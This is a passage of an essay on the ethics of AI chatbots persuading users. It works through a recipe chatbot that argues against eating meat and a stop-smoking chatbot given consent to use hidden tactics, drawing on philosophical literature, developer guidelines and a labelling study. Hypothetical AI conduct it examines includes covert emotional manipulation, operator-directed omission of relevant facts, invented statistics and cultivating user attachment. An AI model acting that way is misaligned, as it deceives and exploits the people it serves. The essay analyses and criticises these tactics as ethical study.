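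The last exception, for "momentous" arguments, matters most for the recipe. These arguments directly concern what is central to a person's identity, worldview or main projects, and could cause far-reaching changes. Arguments about how to achieve a goal the person already has are usually mundane, unless they call for a major and lasting change in behaviour or the stakes are very high. "Lentils would make this cheaper" is mundane. If the cook accepted that it is wrong to eat animals, she would have to change what she does every day, and perhaps how she thinks of everyone she eats with. The argument might still matter little to her, just as an argument about God's existence means little to a comfortable agnostic and a great deal to a believer troubled by doubt. Stevens and Casey say that arguers who suspect they are about to say something momentous should ask first. A chatbot that knows only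 that the cook wants stew has reason to suspect that an argument against eating animals would be momentous for her.

The notice is little help here even when it works perfectly, because it protects people who want the truth about the question being discussed. On very important subjects, some people would rather not hear even a good reason to change their minds, because they would lose too much by doing so.

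A campaigner for animals might reply that the suffering of cattle matters far more than the cook's peace of mind. Stevens and Casey allow for this, since they hold that the wellbeing of third parties can outweigh the reasons for asking consent. But people who campaign against abortion or vaccines also believe they are protecting third parties. If sincere conviction were enough to outweigh the need for consent, few campaigners would need to ask for it.

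Stevens and Casey think that even an arguer who has no duty to ask permission should normally stop when told to, because the listener knows better than he does which of her beliefs are central and what state she is in. If the cook types "just the recipe, please", the chatbot should drop the subject. Permission also covers less than arguers may assume. A debate about criminal sentencing can lead logically to whether God foresees everything, and someone who agreed to discuss the first subject may not want to discuss the second. Similarly, a cook who agrees to hear about iron and cholesterol has not agreed to hear about slaughterhouses.

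A related debate concerns choices that change people so much that they cannot know beforehand what life will be like afterwards, such as becoming a parent. Akhlaghi (2022), in *Transformative experience and the right to revelatory autonomy*, argues that people have a moral right to discover for themselves who they will become through such choices. According to the University of Cambridge, he accepts that giving someone facts on request can be justified. But offering reasons as though one knew better than the other person what the experience would be like for them disrespects the right. By that standard, the chatbot may answer a question about the emissions from beef farming, but it should not assure the cook that she will never miss meat.

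*Is There a Right to Revelatory Autonomy?* objects that the proposed right covers some choices it shouldn't and many that are unlikely to transform anyone. It agrees, however, that interfering with such choices, even by rational persuasion, is justified much less often than people think. In *Don't Tell Me to Change*, Silver (2026) defends a right to refuse transformative experiences and argues that many of the supposed demands of morality would require people to give up that right. Giving up beef would transform few people that deeply, though it might transform a cattle farmer.

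### Whether reasons need permission at all

All these exceptions assume that good reasons can violate someone's autonomy. Many moral philosophers and legal scholars recognise a right against significant interference with one's mind without consent, but it is unclear why this right should forbid slipping someone a drug and permit arguing with them. In *The Right to Mental Autonomy*, Ratoff (2024) argues that it is a right to form attitudes in light of reasons, so giving someone reasons doesn't violate it. It protects people against brain surgery without consent, subliminal messages, and advertising or nudges that give no reasons. On this view, the only fully permissible ways to influence someone's thinking are those that try to engage their rational faculties.

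On this account, the recipe chatbot did not infringe the cook's mental autonomy, because it gave her reasons. She may find it annoying, but she has no more claim against it than against a newspaper column she wishes she hadn't read. The account is simple and captures something important, since most people feel a sharp difference between an argument and a drug. But the person who cannot leave an unfaithful partner is a difficult case for it. If autonomy is only about forming beliefs in light of reasons, a friend who insists on presenting the evidence respects it fully. That seems wrong, because people exercise judgement about what to think about as well as what to conclude.

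It is also hard to distinguish giving someone reasons from merely causing a reaction. McKenna (2025), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion*, considers a video of a factory farm with hardly any narration. The video states no moral reasons, and would be less powerful if it did. Yet someone who turns against factory farming after watching it has responded to genuine reasons, as rationally as if they had read an argument. It is unclear whether Ratoff's right would protect the cook if the chatbot had shown her that video.

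McKenna's main point is that it can be wrong to persuade someone even if it is rational for them to change their mind. He takes an example from the philosopher George Tsai, in which a father bombards his daughter with arguments for going to law school instead of studying philosophy. The arguments may be good, and it might be rational for her to accept them. But she feels pressure from her father as well as from the arguments themselves, which makes it harder for her to think the decision through on her own. In McKenna's own example, a doctor who is enthusiastic about a medical device argues at length that his patient, Craig, should use it. The doctor knows little about how the device would fit into Craig's life, and he controls which treatments Craig can have.

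Both persuaders have power over the person they want to persuade, but the recipe chatbot has very little over the cook. She doesn't depend on its approval and can find another recipe in seconds. McKenna's argument would apply more strongly if the chatbot made her read the case against meat before giving her the recipe, or if it belonged to a health service and she needed it to book an appointment. His account therefore puts less weight than Stevens and Casey's on how deeply an argument affects someone's life, and more on who is making it.

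### How accurate arguments can still wrong people

Mitchell and Douglas (2024), in *Wrongful Rational Persuasion Online*, argue that even textbook rational persuasion can be wrong unless something justifies it. They count an exchange as rational persuasion if the persuader changes the listener's attitude only by giving her reasons, the listener changes it because she recognises some of those reasons, and the persuader intends all of this. They consider five possible reasons why a form of influence is bad: it interferes with people's autonomy, leads them into mistakes, treats them as less than equals, harms them, or comes from someone who lacks the standing to influence them. They argue that any of these can apply to rational persuasion.

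Their main example of standing is Bertha, who has just learned she is pregnant and is unsure whether to have an abortion. Alice, an acquaintance, has excellent reasons for preferring one option. Offering them before Bertha has had time to think would intrude on her deliberation, and offering them after she has decided would imply that she decided badly. Alice lacks the standing to speak up, though a close friend might have it.

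What someone cooks for dinner is much less intimate, and Mitchell and Douglas think advice is more likely to be acceptable when it is offered as a suggestion and leaves the choice to the listener. So a chatbot that mentions a vegetarian version in one sentence would wrong the cook very little, if at all. Several insistent paragraphs would be harder to defend, because the chatbot is in effect a stranger. Mitchell and Douglas also discuss people who feel close to a celebrity who does not know they exist. This feeling makes them more receptive to the celebrity's advice but doesn't give the celebrity any standing to advise them. Mitchell and Douglas do not extend this point to chatbots, but it seems to apply to a user who talks to the same one every evening.

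A persuader can also do wrong while saying only true things. Mitchell and Douglas describe Daphne, who knows that a shop is closed and wants Charles to think it is open. She tells him that it normally opens at this hour, that the sign in the window says so and that it is a weekday. She has deceived him, even though each statement is true and is real evidence that the shop is open.

Daphne knows that her conclusion is false. In *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, Breakey (2023) considers a harder case, in which the persuader sincerely believes what she is arguing for. She knows a true fact that the listener would probably count against her view, but leaves it out because she thinks it would mislead him. The listener has no compelling reason to expect this omission. Breakey calls this "rational manipulation" and considers it wrong, because the listener agreed to a discussion in which he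 would hear what he would consider relevant, and the persuader is secretly conducting a different kind. It also fails Breakey's "sunlight test", because it works only if the listener doesn't know about it.

Suppose the chatbot's operator sincerely believes that everyone should give up meat, and has told it not to mention that people who do may need to plan for iron and vitamin B12. The paragraphs are still accurate, but they leave out something the cook would have wanted to know. Breakey accepts that a persuader who is short of time may stick to her best points, but not that she can keep using this excuse in a long discussion. A chatbot can hardly use it, because it can write another paragraph in a second.

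Mitchell and Douglas think that the internet makes such wrongs more common, and sometimes worse, because persuaders can quickly reach enormous numbers of people and aim each message precisely. A politician might talk about jobs to one audience and gay rights to another, each time leaving out whatever would lose him votes. The philosopher Claudia Mills defends this, arguing that nobody can cover everything and that it makes sense to discuss what the audience cares about. Mitchell and Douglas reply that he chooses topics for their effect on votes, not for their importance to the audience. Often, though, the same topics meet both criteria. If the cook is worried about her heart, then saturated fat is both the most effective thing to mention and the most relevant. The persuader wrongs her when the most effective topics are not the most relevant ones and he chooses by effect, for instance when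 the chatbot tells her about fat but not about iron because mentioning iron would lose the argument.

Mitchell and Douglas concede that there is only thin evidence that precise targeting makes persuasion much more powerful. They cite an experiment with Facebook advertisements before the 2018 Texas midterm elections. Overall, the advertisements changed turnout by only −0.04 percentage points, but those about abortion raised women's turnout by 1.86 points in competitive districts. Since there was almost no overall effect, one positive result in a subgroup could easily be chance. Their case does not depend on large effects, however, because a misleading selection of facts that convinces one reader in a thousand still misleads thousands of people if millions read it.

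Another question is who commits the wrong. Mitchell and Douglas's definition requires an intention to persuade, which they assume belongs to the person or organisation behind a message. They leave open whether software without intentions could wrong anyone by itself. If the operator told the chatbot to argue against meat, the question hardly matters, because the operator is the persuader. If the chatbot picked up the habit in training, the cook reads the same words, but it is less clear that anyone has tried to persuade her.

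### Beliefs that people have personal reasons to keep

Marshall, in *Political Persuasion is Prima Facie Disrespectful*, is the most demanding of these critics, although he says he favours persuasion. He argues that trying to change someone's political beliefs should be presumed disrespectful unless something defeats the presumption. His argument covers any belief that a person keeps largely for personal reasons unrelated to its truth, such as staying close to family or friends, and that she or people around her take as a sign that she thinks well.

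If the cook's views about meat have both features, a persuader has three options, and Marshall thinks each is disrespectful in its own way:

- **Ignore her personal reasons.** The chatbot sets out the case against meat as if nothing else were at stake. But the stew is her grandmother's, and her family eats it together every Sunday. Trying to change her mind without regard for this is insensitive.
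- **Mention them openly.** The chatbot tells her that she believes meat-eating is acceptable mainly because her family does it. This may be true, but it insults her as a thinker.
- **Work around them quietly.** The chatbot praises her cooking, asks about her grandmother and tells a touching story about a farmer who gave up cattle. This avoids the insult, but it uses her attachments to move her and conceals that it is doing so, which makes it manipulative.

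Marshall's real example of quiet handling is a method that David Broockman and Joshua Kalla tested with political canvassers in the United States. The canvassers listened without judging, exchanged personal stories with voters and encouraged them to draw the intended lesson themselves. Conversations of about ten minutes reduced prejudice against transgender people and undocumented immigrants by several percentage points for months. Marshall thinks the results may well justify the method. But he also thinks the voters could reasonably feel some resentment, because the canvassers appeared open-minded when they were not and did not disclose that they had trained in a technique for lowering people's defences.

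Marshall's argument depends on psychology as well as ethics. One large replication found that people's social identity affects how they evaluate evidence, but Marshall acknowledges that nobody knows what proportion of political beliefs have the two features. Many people's views about meat probably lack the second, because they eat it out of habit and do not regard this as an intellectual achievement. Marshall says a persuader can avoid the trilemma in such cases by speaking openly about someone's attachments without insulting their intelligence.

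The third option is also less sinister than the image of a puppeteer suggests. McKenna argues that presenting climate change to conservatives as a business opportunity can remove an obstacle that kept them from considering the evidence, so that their change of mind is rational. A chatbot might do the same for the cook by giving her a bean version of her grandmother's stew. Marshall can answer that the chatbot is still acting by stealth, even if it makes her more rational, and McKenna himself denies that a rational result makes the method permissible. But that is an objection to the concealment, and taking account of the cook's feelings is not in itself wrong.

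### When the user asks, can leave or knows who set the goal

Suppose the cook raises the subject herself and asks whether she should eat beef at all. On Stevens and Casey's view, she has now agreed to hear an argument on that question. Mitchell and Douglas accept that someone who looks for reasons shows she is ready for them, so the complaint about timing no longer applies, though a stranger may still be the wrong adviser on an intimate matter. Ratoff's verdict stays the same, because the chatbot was already giving her reasons.

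Marshall agrees that consent can remove the disrespect entirely, but only if it is rational and fully informed. He imagines a man at a booth with a sign inviting passers-by to change his mind about the moon landings. A skilled persuader who overturns the man's whole worldview, ignoring signs that this is devastating him, may still be insensitive, because the man didn't realise what he could lose when he invited the argument. The cook who asks about beef may likewise expect a few facts about health, and a considerate persuader would notice if the conversation began to upset her.

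Being able to leave protects her less than it seems to, because she can stop reading but can't undo her understanding of what she has already read. *Rational Persuasion, Effort and 'Easy Resistibility'* (2025) examines the idea that influence is acceptable if people can easily resist it. It argues that if "easily" means without much effort, standard cases of rational persuasion fail the test. A sound argument can be very hard to resist, and this is hardly a fault in it. The option to leave is therefore most useful before the argument begins. The chatbot could give the recipe and add one line offering to explain why some people avoid beef. The offer would influence her slightly, as Stevens and Casey's objection predicts, but she could decline it with almost no effort.

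It also matters whether the cook knows who set the chatbot's goal. If the recipe comes from an animal charity's chatbot, she can expect to hear one side and look elsewhere for the other. Breakey thinks it is hard to call selective argument manipulative when people know the persuader's role, as they do with salespeople and politicians. A general-purpose assistant gives her no such warning. If a maker of meat substitutes has secretly paid for the paragraphs, they may be entirely true and still mislead her about why she is reading them. Mitchell and Douglas count a false impression of the speaker's intentions among the mistakes that can make influence wrong.

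But a cook may know whose argument she is reading and still not have wanted one. And if she asks for the case against beef expecting to hear both sides, she hasn't consented to a version that leaves out awkward facts. To consent to that, she would have to know that the chatbot might omit things and agree anyway.

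## Whether a person can agree to be manipulated

The cook who asks for the case against beef could knowingly accept that the chatbot will leave things out. Some people may want to accept much more than that. Suppose a man who has failed four times to give up smoking asks a chatbot to talk him out of cigarettes. It could go about this in four ways:

- It gives reasons only. It explains what smoke does to the lungs and arteries, what the habit costs him and which treatments help people stop.
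- It names its emotional appeals in advance. It warns him that it will ask him to picture his daughter hearing his diagnosis, and he tells it to go ahead.
- It uses hidden tactics that he has agreed to in general terms. He types "do whatever works, and don't tell me how". The chatbot then brings up smoking when he is tired and lonely, flatters him as someone who finishes what he starts, and says that cigarettes double his risk of some disease without mentioning that the disease is very rare.
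- It cites false statistics. It tells him that nine in ten smokers of his age will be dead within ten years, a figure it has made up.

Some writers think that consent can excuse manipulation. Sunstein (2016), in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, imagines an alcoholic who begs his wife to use any technique, including manipulation, to help him stop drinking. Sunstein (2025), in *Evaluating Manipulation*, argues that manipulation is wrong because it fails to respect people's autonomy and dignity, and because it displaces the choices of those whose lives are at stake. The alcoholic's request seems to meet both objections, since he chose to be manipulated. The political theorist Martin Wilkinson agrees that manipulation may not be "even a bit wrong" when its target agrees to it. In his own, milder example, he took eight years to join a pension scheme and would have been glad of one that enrolled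 him automatically.

The smoker is in much the same position, because he knows his weakness and wants help working around it. But whether his permission excuses a particular tactic depends on why that tactic would be wrong without it.

### What consent would have to put right

If manipulation is hidden influence, as Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum hold, it is wrong because of what the smoker does not know. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, explain why this is supposed to matter. People who have been rationally persuaded understand how and why their beliefs changed and can endorse the new ones as their own, but those who discover that someone has manipulated them feel "played" and can't make sense of their own motives.

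On this account, the named emotional appeals are not manipulation, because nothing about them is hidden, but the false statistics clearly are. The hidden tactics are harder to classify, because the smoker knows he is being influenced but not how. Susser and his co-authors also ask whether the person could easily become aware of the influence. The smoker could if the chatbot will explain any message when he asks, but not if its operator has told it never to explain. The same flattery could therefore count as manipulation in one service and not in another.

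The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two other views. Radim Belohrad holds that manipulators hide their intentions, while Robert Goodin's test asks whether an influence is deceptive and whether it goes against the target's presumed will. The smoker knows what the chatbot is trying to do, because he gave it the job, and its tactics serve his will. On both views, his consent would mean that the hidden tactics were not manipulation. That conclusion seems too quick, because a man who asks to be tricked can still be tricked, even if he has nothing to complain about.

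Rival accounts focus on reasons. Moti Gorin describes manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. Massimo Renzo says that manipulators intentionally interfere with people's efforts to respond to their reasons, so that those people do something they have no good reason to do, or do the right thing for the wrong reason. A smoker who quits because of the invented death rate has done the right thing for the wrong reason, even if they consented to being manipulated.

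Consent may still affect how strong a complaint the smoker has. Renzo thinks manipulation is wrong because it uses a person's ability to reason for the manipulator's ends. He thinks this applies even to manipulation for someone's own good, because the manipulator imposes the aim of making sure that the person succeeds. But the smoker set that aim himself, so Renzo's objection is much weaker in his case.

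Emotional appeals can track reasons. The Encyclopedia notes that graphic portrayals of the dangers of smoking are not obviously manipulative, even when they tell people nothing new. Wilkinson's *Can Manipulative Health Campaigns Be Justified?* describes a harder case, an advertisement funded by California's health department. Glamorous men at a black-tie event light cigarettes as a beautiful woman approaches, the cigarettes wilt, and she walks away. A voiceover then links smoking with impotence. The advertisement cites a medical risk, but much of its power comes from embarrassment. The chatbot's appeal involving the smoker's daughter is easier to defend, because she really might have to hear that diagnosis and he has reason to dread it. The appeal would be harder to defend if the chatbot told him, with no evidence, that she would never forgive him.

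Robert Noggle, who wrote the Encyclopedia's entry, tries to bring trickery and pressure under one definition in his 2025 book on manipulation. His "Mistake Account" defines manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake. Trickery puts a mistake into someone's state of mind, while pressure induces an akratic choice, one that goes against their own better judgement. A mother makes this second kind of mistake if she buys her son a phone just to stop him nagging, though she still thinks he is too young for one.

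The smoker's case is the reverse of this example, because he is already acting against his better judgement when he lights a cigarette after resolving to stop. If the chatbot nags him until he throws the packet away, its pressure has helped him act on that judgement. On Noggle's account, the nagging may therefore not be manipulation, whether or not he consented to it. Giving him the false statistics plainly is manipulation, because a false belief is a mistake even when someone has asked for it.

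Noggle concludes that manipulation is bad because mistakes are bad. Critics doubt that pressure always works through akrasia, or weakness of will. They also doubt that the badness of mistakes explains why people experience manipulation as a violation. This second doubt matters for consent, because permission can stop an intrusion from being a violation, as it does when a guest walks into a house, but it can't make a false belief true. At most, the smoker can decide that being wrong about a number is an acceptable tradeoff.

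### Manipulation as the breach of a right

In *The Wrong of Wrongful Manipulation* (2023), Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some other right against interference. She calls this the "Reductive View" (abstract reprinted by Soziopolis). She supports it with cases in which someone makes another person's reasoning worse but, in her opinion, does nothing wrong. For example, a shop assistant shows a customer the expensive suits first so that the ties seem cheap afterwards, and a basketball player taunts an opponent for playing safe to goad him into taking bad risks.

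Parmer (2024), in *Manipulation in Work and Play*, replies that many of these tactics are more controversial than Gibert allows. For example, American football penalises unsportsmanlike conduct, and lawyers in the United States have duties of candour to the court. Parmer adds that even if the tactics are permissible, manipulation could still be wrong by default, just as knocking someone out is generally wrong even though boxing permits it. He also thinks Gibert needs to explain why so many people complain of being manipulated if manipulation is never what they are really objecting to.

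Gibert and Parmer disagree about how much the smoker gives up by agreeing to be manipulated. Gibert argues that people in a negotiation cannot have agreed to have their reasoning made worse, because then any tactic would be legitimate, including shaming someone with sensitive information about his past. Parmer answers that permissions are always selective. Someone who invites a visitor into the house has not given him permission to break down the door. Suppose the chatbot searches the smoker's private messages to his doctor and uses what it finds to frighten him. On Parmer's view, the smoker can't complain that it played on his feelings, since he agreed to that, but he can complain about the breach of privacy. This seems right, and it makes consent to manipulation much less alarming, because the smoker keeps his other protections.

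Others think people need a right that protects the mind itself. One contributor to the Society for Applied Philosophy's *Abstracts SAP Annual Conference 2026* (2026) accepts much of Gibert's argument but holds that some sales tactics are wrong only because they cross a mental boundary without authorisation. Consent or social conventions with real moral authority can authorise the crossing. The Uehiro Oxford Institute's *New open access book 'Protecting Minds'* describes a 2026 book in which Thomas Douglas defends a similar right. It protects people against actions that significantly alter their mental states through processes that don't respond to reasons, such as subliminal images and conditioning.

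A competent adult can usually waive rights of this kind, as he does when he lets a surgeon cut him. If the hidden tactics are wrong because they violate such rights, valid permission from the smoker could excuse them. The false statistics also involve the right not to be misled. Agreeing to "whatever works" doesn't obviously waive that right, because people who ask for help generally assume that the helper won't lie to them.

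### Agreeing to a debate and hearing half the evidence

Even a sincere persuader who gives only reasons can manipulate by leaving things out. In Breakey's main example, Bob has agreed to discuss the ethics of abortion with Anna, who withholds some facts about fetal development that would make him wary of her position.

Much depends on what Bob has reason to expect, and Breakey describes several things that can shape his expectations. Jurors know that rules of evidence keep some facts from them. An openly hostile opponent gives fair warning that she will not help the other side, and someone talking to a scientist has little reason to expect her to raise pseudoscience. When the signals conflict, the persuader may think her role is obvious while the listener takes her for an honest broker.

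The smoker has asked for an advocate, so he can expect the chatbot to dwell on the case for quitting. If he has only asked it to argue, he has little to complain about when it never mentions that many people gain weight after they stop. But if he breaks off to ask what the first month will be like, he is asking for information and has no compelling reason to expect a one-sided answer. He is likely to confuse advocacy with advice, because a chatbot sounds the same when it gives either. An easy remedy is for the chatbot to say at the start that it will argue one side, and that he can ask for the other at any time.

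### When manipulation spoils the consent

The rule in medical ethics that manipulation invalidates consent does not prevent a person from consenting to be manipulated. The rule concerns manipulation that produces the consent, whereas the smoker's permission covers manipulation that comes afterwards, provided he makes his request before the chatbot has tried any tactics on him. Similarly, a patient can agree to a general anaesthetic even though nobody can agree to anything while under one.

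The smoker's permission does become circular if the chatbot manipulates him to get it. *When Consent Doesn't Work* (Hyams, 2011) gives the example of someone who pushes another person down a hole and then charges a million pounds to lower a rope. The victim's agreement to pay seems worthless, because the person charging for the rope created the need for it. A chatbot would be doing something similar if it frightened the smoker with an invented death rate and then offered to take charge of his recovery.

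Hyams observes that people's intuitions about missing information also depend on why it is missing. They tend to think that consent fails when someone deliberately withholds facts or supplies false ones, but not when the ignorance is the person's own fault. A smoker who doesn't bother to read a clear half-page explanation has probably still consented, but he hasn't consented if the service conceals that its owner sells nicotine pouches and will steer him towards them.

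A harder problem arises once the programme is under way. Suppose in the third week the chatbot asks the smoker whether it may also message his wife, and he says yes. By then he may trust it partly because of tactics he cannot see. Hyams points out that consent from a patient just waking from an operation seems ineffective for most purposes, even though the patient chose to have the anaesthetic. The smoker's agreement has a similar weakness. So any extension should need fresh permission, given away from the chatbot's persuasion, such as on a plain settings page or in a conversation with a nurse.

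Competence matters more as the stakes rise. Hyams notes that a little girl can agree to buy a chocolate mouse but not to have surgery. A fifteen-year-old who vapes can ask for reasons to stop, but it's doubtful that she can consent to hidden tactics. There may also be things that nobody can effectively consent to, and Hyams suggests that we recognise such limits partly to protect people from what hardly ever benefits them. Giving up smoking benefits almost everyone who does it, so a general limit on consenting to be manipulated into quitting would be hard to defend. A limit on consenting to a request like "make me hate myself until I stop" would be easier to defend.

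### Permission for methods that nobody has named

Even if nobody has tampered with the smoker's consent, he may not know what he has agreed to. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* argues that people need to understand only that they are giving consent, how to exercise their right to give or refuse it, and what they are being asked to consent to. The smoker plainly meets the first two conditions, but "whatever works" may not describe anything definite enough for him to meet the third.

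Hardly anyone consents to details, which is one argument for accepting vague permission. A patient agrees to a knee operation without approving each cut, and asking readers to approve a novel's twist would ruin the novel. But the patient knows the kind of thing that surgeons do to knees, and settled professional practice fills in the rest. Chatbots that talk people out of smoking have no settled practice, so a man who tells one to do whatever works knows much less about what he is agreeing to.

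He could make the permission definite without spoiling the tactics by agreeing to kinds of method and to limits. He might allow flattery, choice of timing and one-sided emphasis, rule out lies and any contact with his family, set an end date six weeks away, and ask to see a full account of the tactics at the end. He still wouldn't know on Tuesday evening that the chatbot had chosen its moment because he sounded lonely, but he would know that it might do so and could have refused to allow it.

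Announcing hidden methods does not achieve this. Sunstein discusses a cinema chain that tells customers its previews will contain subliminal advertisements, and thinks they could still fairly object. They wanted to see a film, and the chain added something they had not asked for. Sunstein therefore thinks that consent can justify manipulation but that transparency is not enough. The smoker's case is different from the cinema's because he wanted the influence itself.

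Secrecy is also less necessary than the smoker assumes, because persuasion often still partly works after people have been told about it. If an appeal to his daughter moves him even when the chatbot names it first, the chatbot has no good reason to hide it. The case for hiding methods covers only tactics that stop working once he can see them, and those tactics fail Breakey's sunlight test. His advance permission only partly satisfies that test, because he understands the general policy but not the particular tactic.

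The false statistics remain a problem even if he tells the chatbot, "Lie to me if you have to." He would have reason to doubt every figure it gave him, including the true ones, so the permission could easily defeat its own purpose. And if he believed he was likely to be dead within ten years, he might stop paying into his pension or put off having another child. He might also repeat the figure to his sister, who smokes and never agreed to be lied to. An emotional appeal mostly affects the decision it was meant to influence, but a false belief also affects every other decision that depends on it.

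### When the influence changes what the person wants

People who consent to something can normally change their minds later, but this protects them little if the influence they agreed to has removed their wish to withdraw. Suppose that after two months the smoker no longer wants cigarettes but also doesn't want to give up the chatbot. He will never withdraw his consent, even though he is free to.

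The loss of the craving is no cause for concern, because he asked for help to stop wanting cigarettes. If every change of preference counted against a treatment, even a successful one would be judged a failure. But he never asked to become attached to the chatbot, and the attachment weakens his ability to judge whether the arrangement still serves him. His saying that he is happy with it is weak evidence that it does, because a manipulated person might say the same.

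The philosopher Richard Pettigrew considers when a preference can support effective consent in the Blog of the APA's *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (2026). It cannot matter simply that a preference came from outside, because nearly all of them do. He compares several people whose preferences formed under unjust social pressure:

- Someone gives away a treasured ornament because a bullying family punished every selfish wish, and generous preferences were the safest ones to have.
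- Someone agrees to dangerous surgery after a lifetime of hearing, from every source, that only productive lives have value.
- Holt never wanted a child but has one because of social penalties and a partner's insistence. After years of attending closely to the child, Holt comes to value being a parent, and later agrees to have another.

Pettigrew thinks that Holt's later consent is fully effective but the others' is not. Threats leave people little opportunity to work out what they want, and one-sided information deprives them of the means to do so. Close attention to the thing itself leaves them free to make up their own minds.

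The smoker has asked for influence, so his case does not involve the injustice in Pettigrew's examples, but comparing the mechanisms is still useful. If the chatbot scolds him after every lapse until wanting to smoke feels dangerous, it resembles the bullying family. If it filters everything he reads about nicotine, it resembles the society that praised only work. But it could also ask him to notice each day how he breathes on the stairs, what his coat smells like and how long a craving lasts. A dislike of smoking that came from those observations would be much more clearly his own, and he could check it against his experience.

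This favours some tactics over others but does not fully solve the problem of withdrawal. A planned interruption would help. The chatbot could stop talking to him for a week, then show him what he wrote at the beginning and a list of the tactics it has used, and resume only if he asks. If his wish to continue depends on constant contact with the chatbot, that wish may fade during the week.

### Self-binding and therapy

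An old defence of arrangements like the smoker's is the story of Ulysses, who wanted to hear the Sirens without steering towards them. He had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to ignore him if he begged for release. Few people would say the crew wronged him by leaving him tied up, because the decision he had made calmly beforehand had more authority than his pleas under the spell.

The smoker can reasonably compare his cravings to the Sirens, but Ulysses knew what the danger was, roughly how long it would last and what the rope would do. The rope restrained his body and left his judgement alone, whereas hidden tactics work on the judgement the smoker would need to decide whether to stop. The argument from self-binding is therefore stronger for restraints the smoker can see, such as an app that delays his cigarette order by an hour, than for secret ones.

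It also matters which later objections the chatbot may resist. If he types at midnight that he's going out to buy a packet, the chatbot can fairly argue back, because this is the craving he asked for help with. But it should stop if he says over breakfast that he has thought about it and wants to end the programme. Some messages will be hard to classify, and a chatbot that has learned to keep him engaged will tend to treat too many of them as cravings. It would be safer to have a fixed rule that a request to end the programme takes effect at once, or after a delay of a few hours if he agreed to that at the start.

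The Stanford Encyclopedia discusses a similar case without consent. Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into keeping to her decision. Many people would think Irving justified overall, but it would have been better if he had found another way. The smoker's request removes part of this objection, because nobody decided to manage him without being asked. But the chatbot still has good grounds to try plain reasons or named appeals first if they would work as well.

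Therapy is a more ordinary precedent. Therapists don't announce the purpose of every question. In motivational interviewing, a method often used with smokers, a client may voice reasons to quit that the therapist has carefully drawn out. Clients accept this when they begin treatment. European law also leaves some room for psychological treatment that a patient has explicitly consented to.

How much consent such methods need is not fully settled. Forsberg, Douglas and Savulescu (2025), in *Is consent to psychological interventions less important than consent to bodily interventions?*, observe that writers discuss the need for valid medical consent much less often for psychological treatment than for bodily treatment. The precedent may therefore show only that people have tolerated vague permission in therapy without examining it closely.

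Therapy also comes with protections that a general chatbot may lack. A therapist has training, a supervisor and a professional body that hears complaints, and will usually explain a technique if the client asks. Therapy sessions also end. If a stop-smoking service reproduced these conditions, the analogy would support a fair amount of indirect influence, but not the invented death rate, because a therapist who made up statistics to frighten a client would be abusing the client's trust.

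### What the developers' rules allow

The companies that build chatbots set their own limits, whatever the smoker may permit in principle. Under the January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave, Claude may appeal to emotion or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant, and should not exploit psychological weaknesses. The constitution also treats influence that Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing as a sign that something has gone wrong, which is close to Breakey's sunlight test.

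Those rules permit the reasons and, if they are accurate, the named appeals to the smoker's daughter, but they count against the hidden tactics. The smoker can still ask for role-play or a one-sided case, such as a fierce anti-smoking speech, because the honesty rules cover sincere assertions and not these requests. They would still count a made-up death rate as a lie if it were presented to him as fact.

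A business that builds a service on Claude can restrict and adjust what Claude does, but cannot turn it against users. Under the constitution, businesses may not order Claude to manipulate users against their interests, for example through false urgency, threats or exploiting their emotions. The phrase "against their interests" could allow a clinic to pressure smokers for their own good, but the general rule against exploiting weaknesses has no such qualification.

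OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, gave explicit instructions more weight in its February 2025 version. It forbade the assistant to steer users in pursuit of its own agenda, including through psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts or selective emphasis. But it treated honesty towards the user as a default that explicit instructions from a business or a user could override. A business could, for example, give the assistant a human persona. Read literally, this gave the assistant more room than Anthropic's rules did to tell frightening falsehoods to a smoker who expressly asked for them, though other parts of the document might have prevented it.

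Letting a business override honesty is much harder to justify than letting the smoker do so. If a clinic instructs its chatbot to exaggerate the risks, it has waived a protection that belongs to its patients. It could ask them to agree when they sign up, but a sentence buried in the terms of service would not be enough. Hyams argues that an act counts as consent only if the person knows that it does and knows what it permits, unless their ignorance is negligent. Patients are hardly negligent in assuming that a health service will tell them the truth.

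## Telling people that they are talking to an AI

At a minimum, a stop-smoking service can tell its patients that the counsellor on the screen is an AI. This is called identity disclosure, and it gives people one of the facts they need to consent to an AI's influence. European Union law requires some disclosure of this kind. Supporters also hope that it will make people think more critically about what they read, and researchers can test whether it does.

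Telling people that a message comes from an AI could make it either more or less persuasive. In earlier studies, people trusted news, health messages and social media posts less when they believed that an AI had written them. But an AI can also seem impartial, with nothing to gain, and admitting a mistake to it is less embarrassing than admitting one to a person. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, Tormala and Lu found that people were more receptive to messages opposing their views when they thought the messages came from an AI. Participants considered AI better informed than a person, less biased and less intent on persuading them.

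### Labels on written messages

In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) asked 1,601 Americans how much they agreed with a policy claim, showed them a message of about 100 words arguing for it, and asked again. The four claims were that geoengineering is too risky to consider, that importing drugs endangers safety and the American drug industry, that colleges should pay their athletes, and that social media platforms should be liable for harmful posts. GPT-4o wrote the messages, citing experts and statistics, and the researchers corrected its factual errors by hand. They chose subjects on which few people have firm views so that the messages would be likely to persuade some participants, which was necessary to test whether a label reduced the effect.

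Everyone assigned to a topic read the same text. The researchers told each participant, at random, that it came from "an expert AI model", that it came from "a policy expert", or nothing about its author. To make the labels convincing, they had participants pick a number from 1 to 10, supposedly to choose which model or expert they would hear from.

Support for the claims rose by 9.74 points out of 100 on average. Gallegos and colleagues report these averages for each label:

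| Label | Rise in support | Rated accuracy | Willingness to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert AI model | 9.44 | 63.49 | 43.93 |
| Human policy expert | 10.73 | 64.75 | 45.66 |
| None | 9.35 | 63.86 | 45.61 |

None of the differences between labels was statistically significant. After adjustment for topic and starting views, support rose 0.11 points more with the AI label than with no label (95% confidence interval −1.73 to +1.96). So the label is unlikely to have removed more than about 1.7 points of an effect of more than 9. The comparison between the AI label and no label matters most for a labelling law, because most human writing would still appear without a label.

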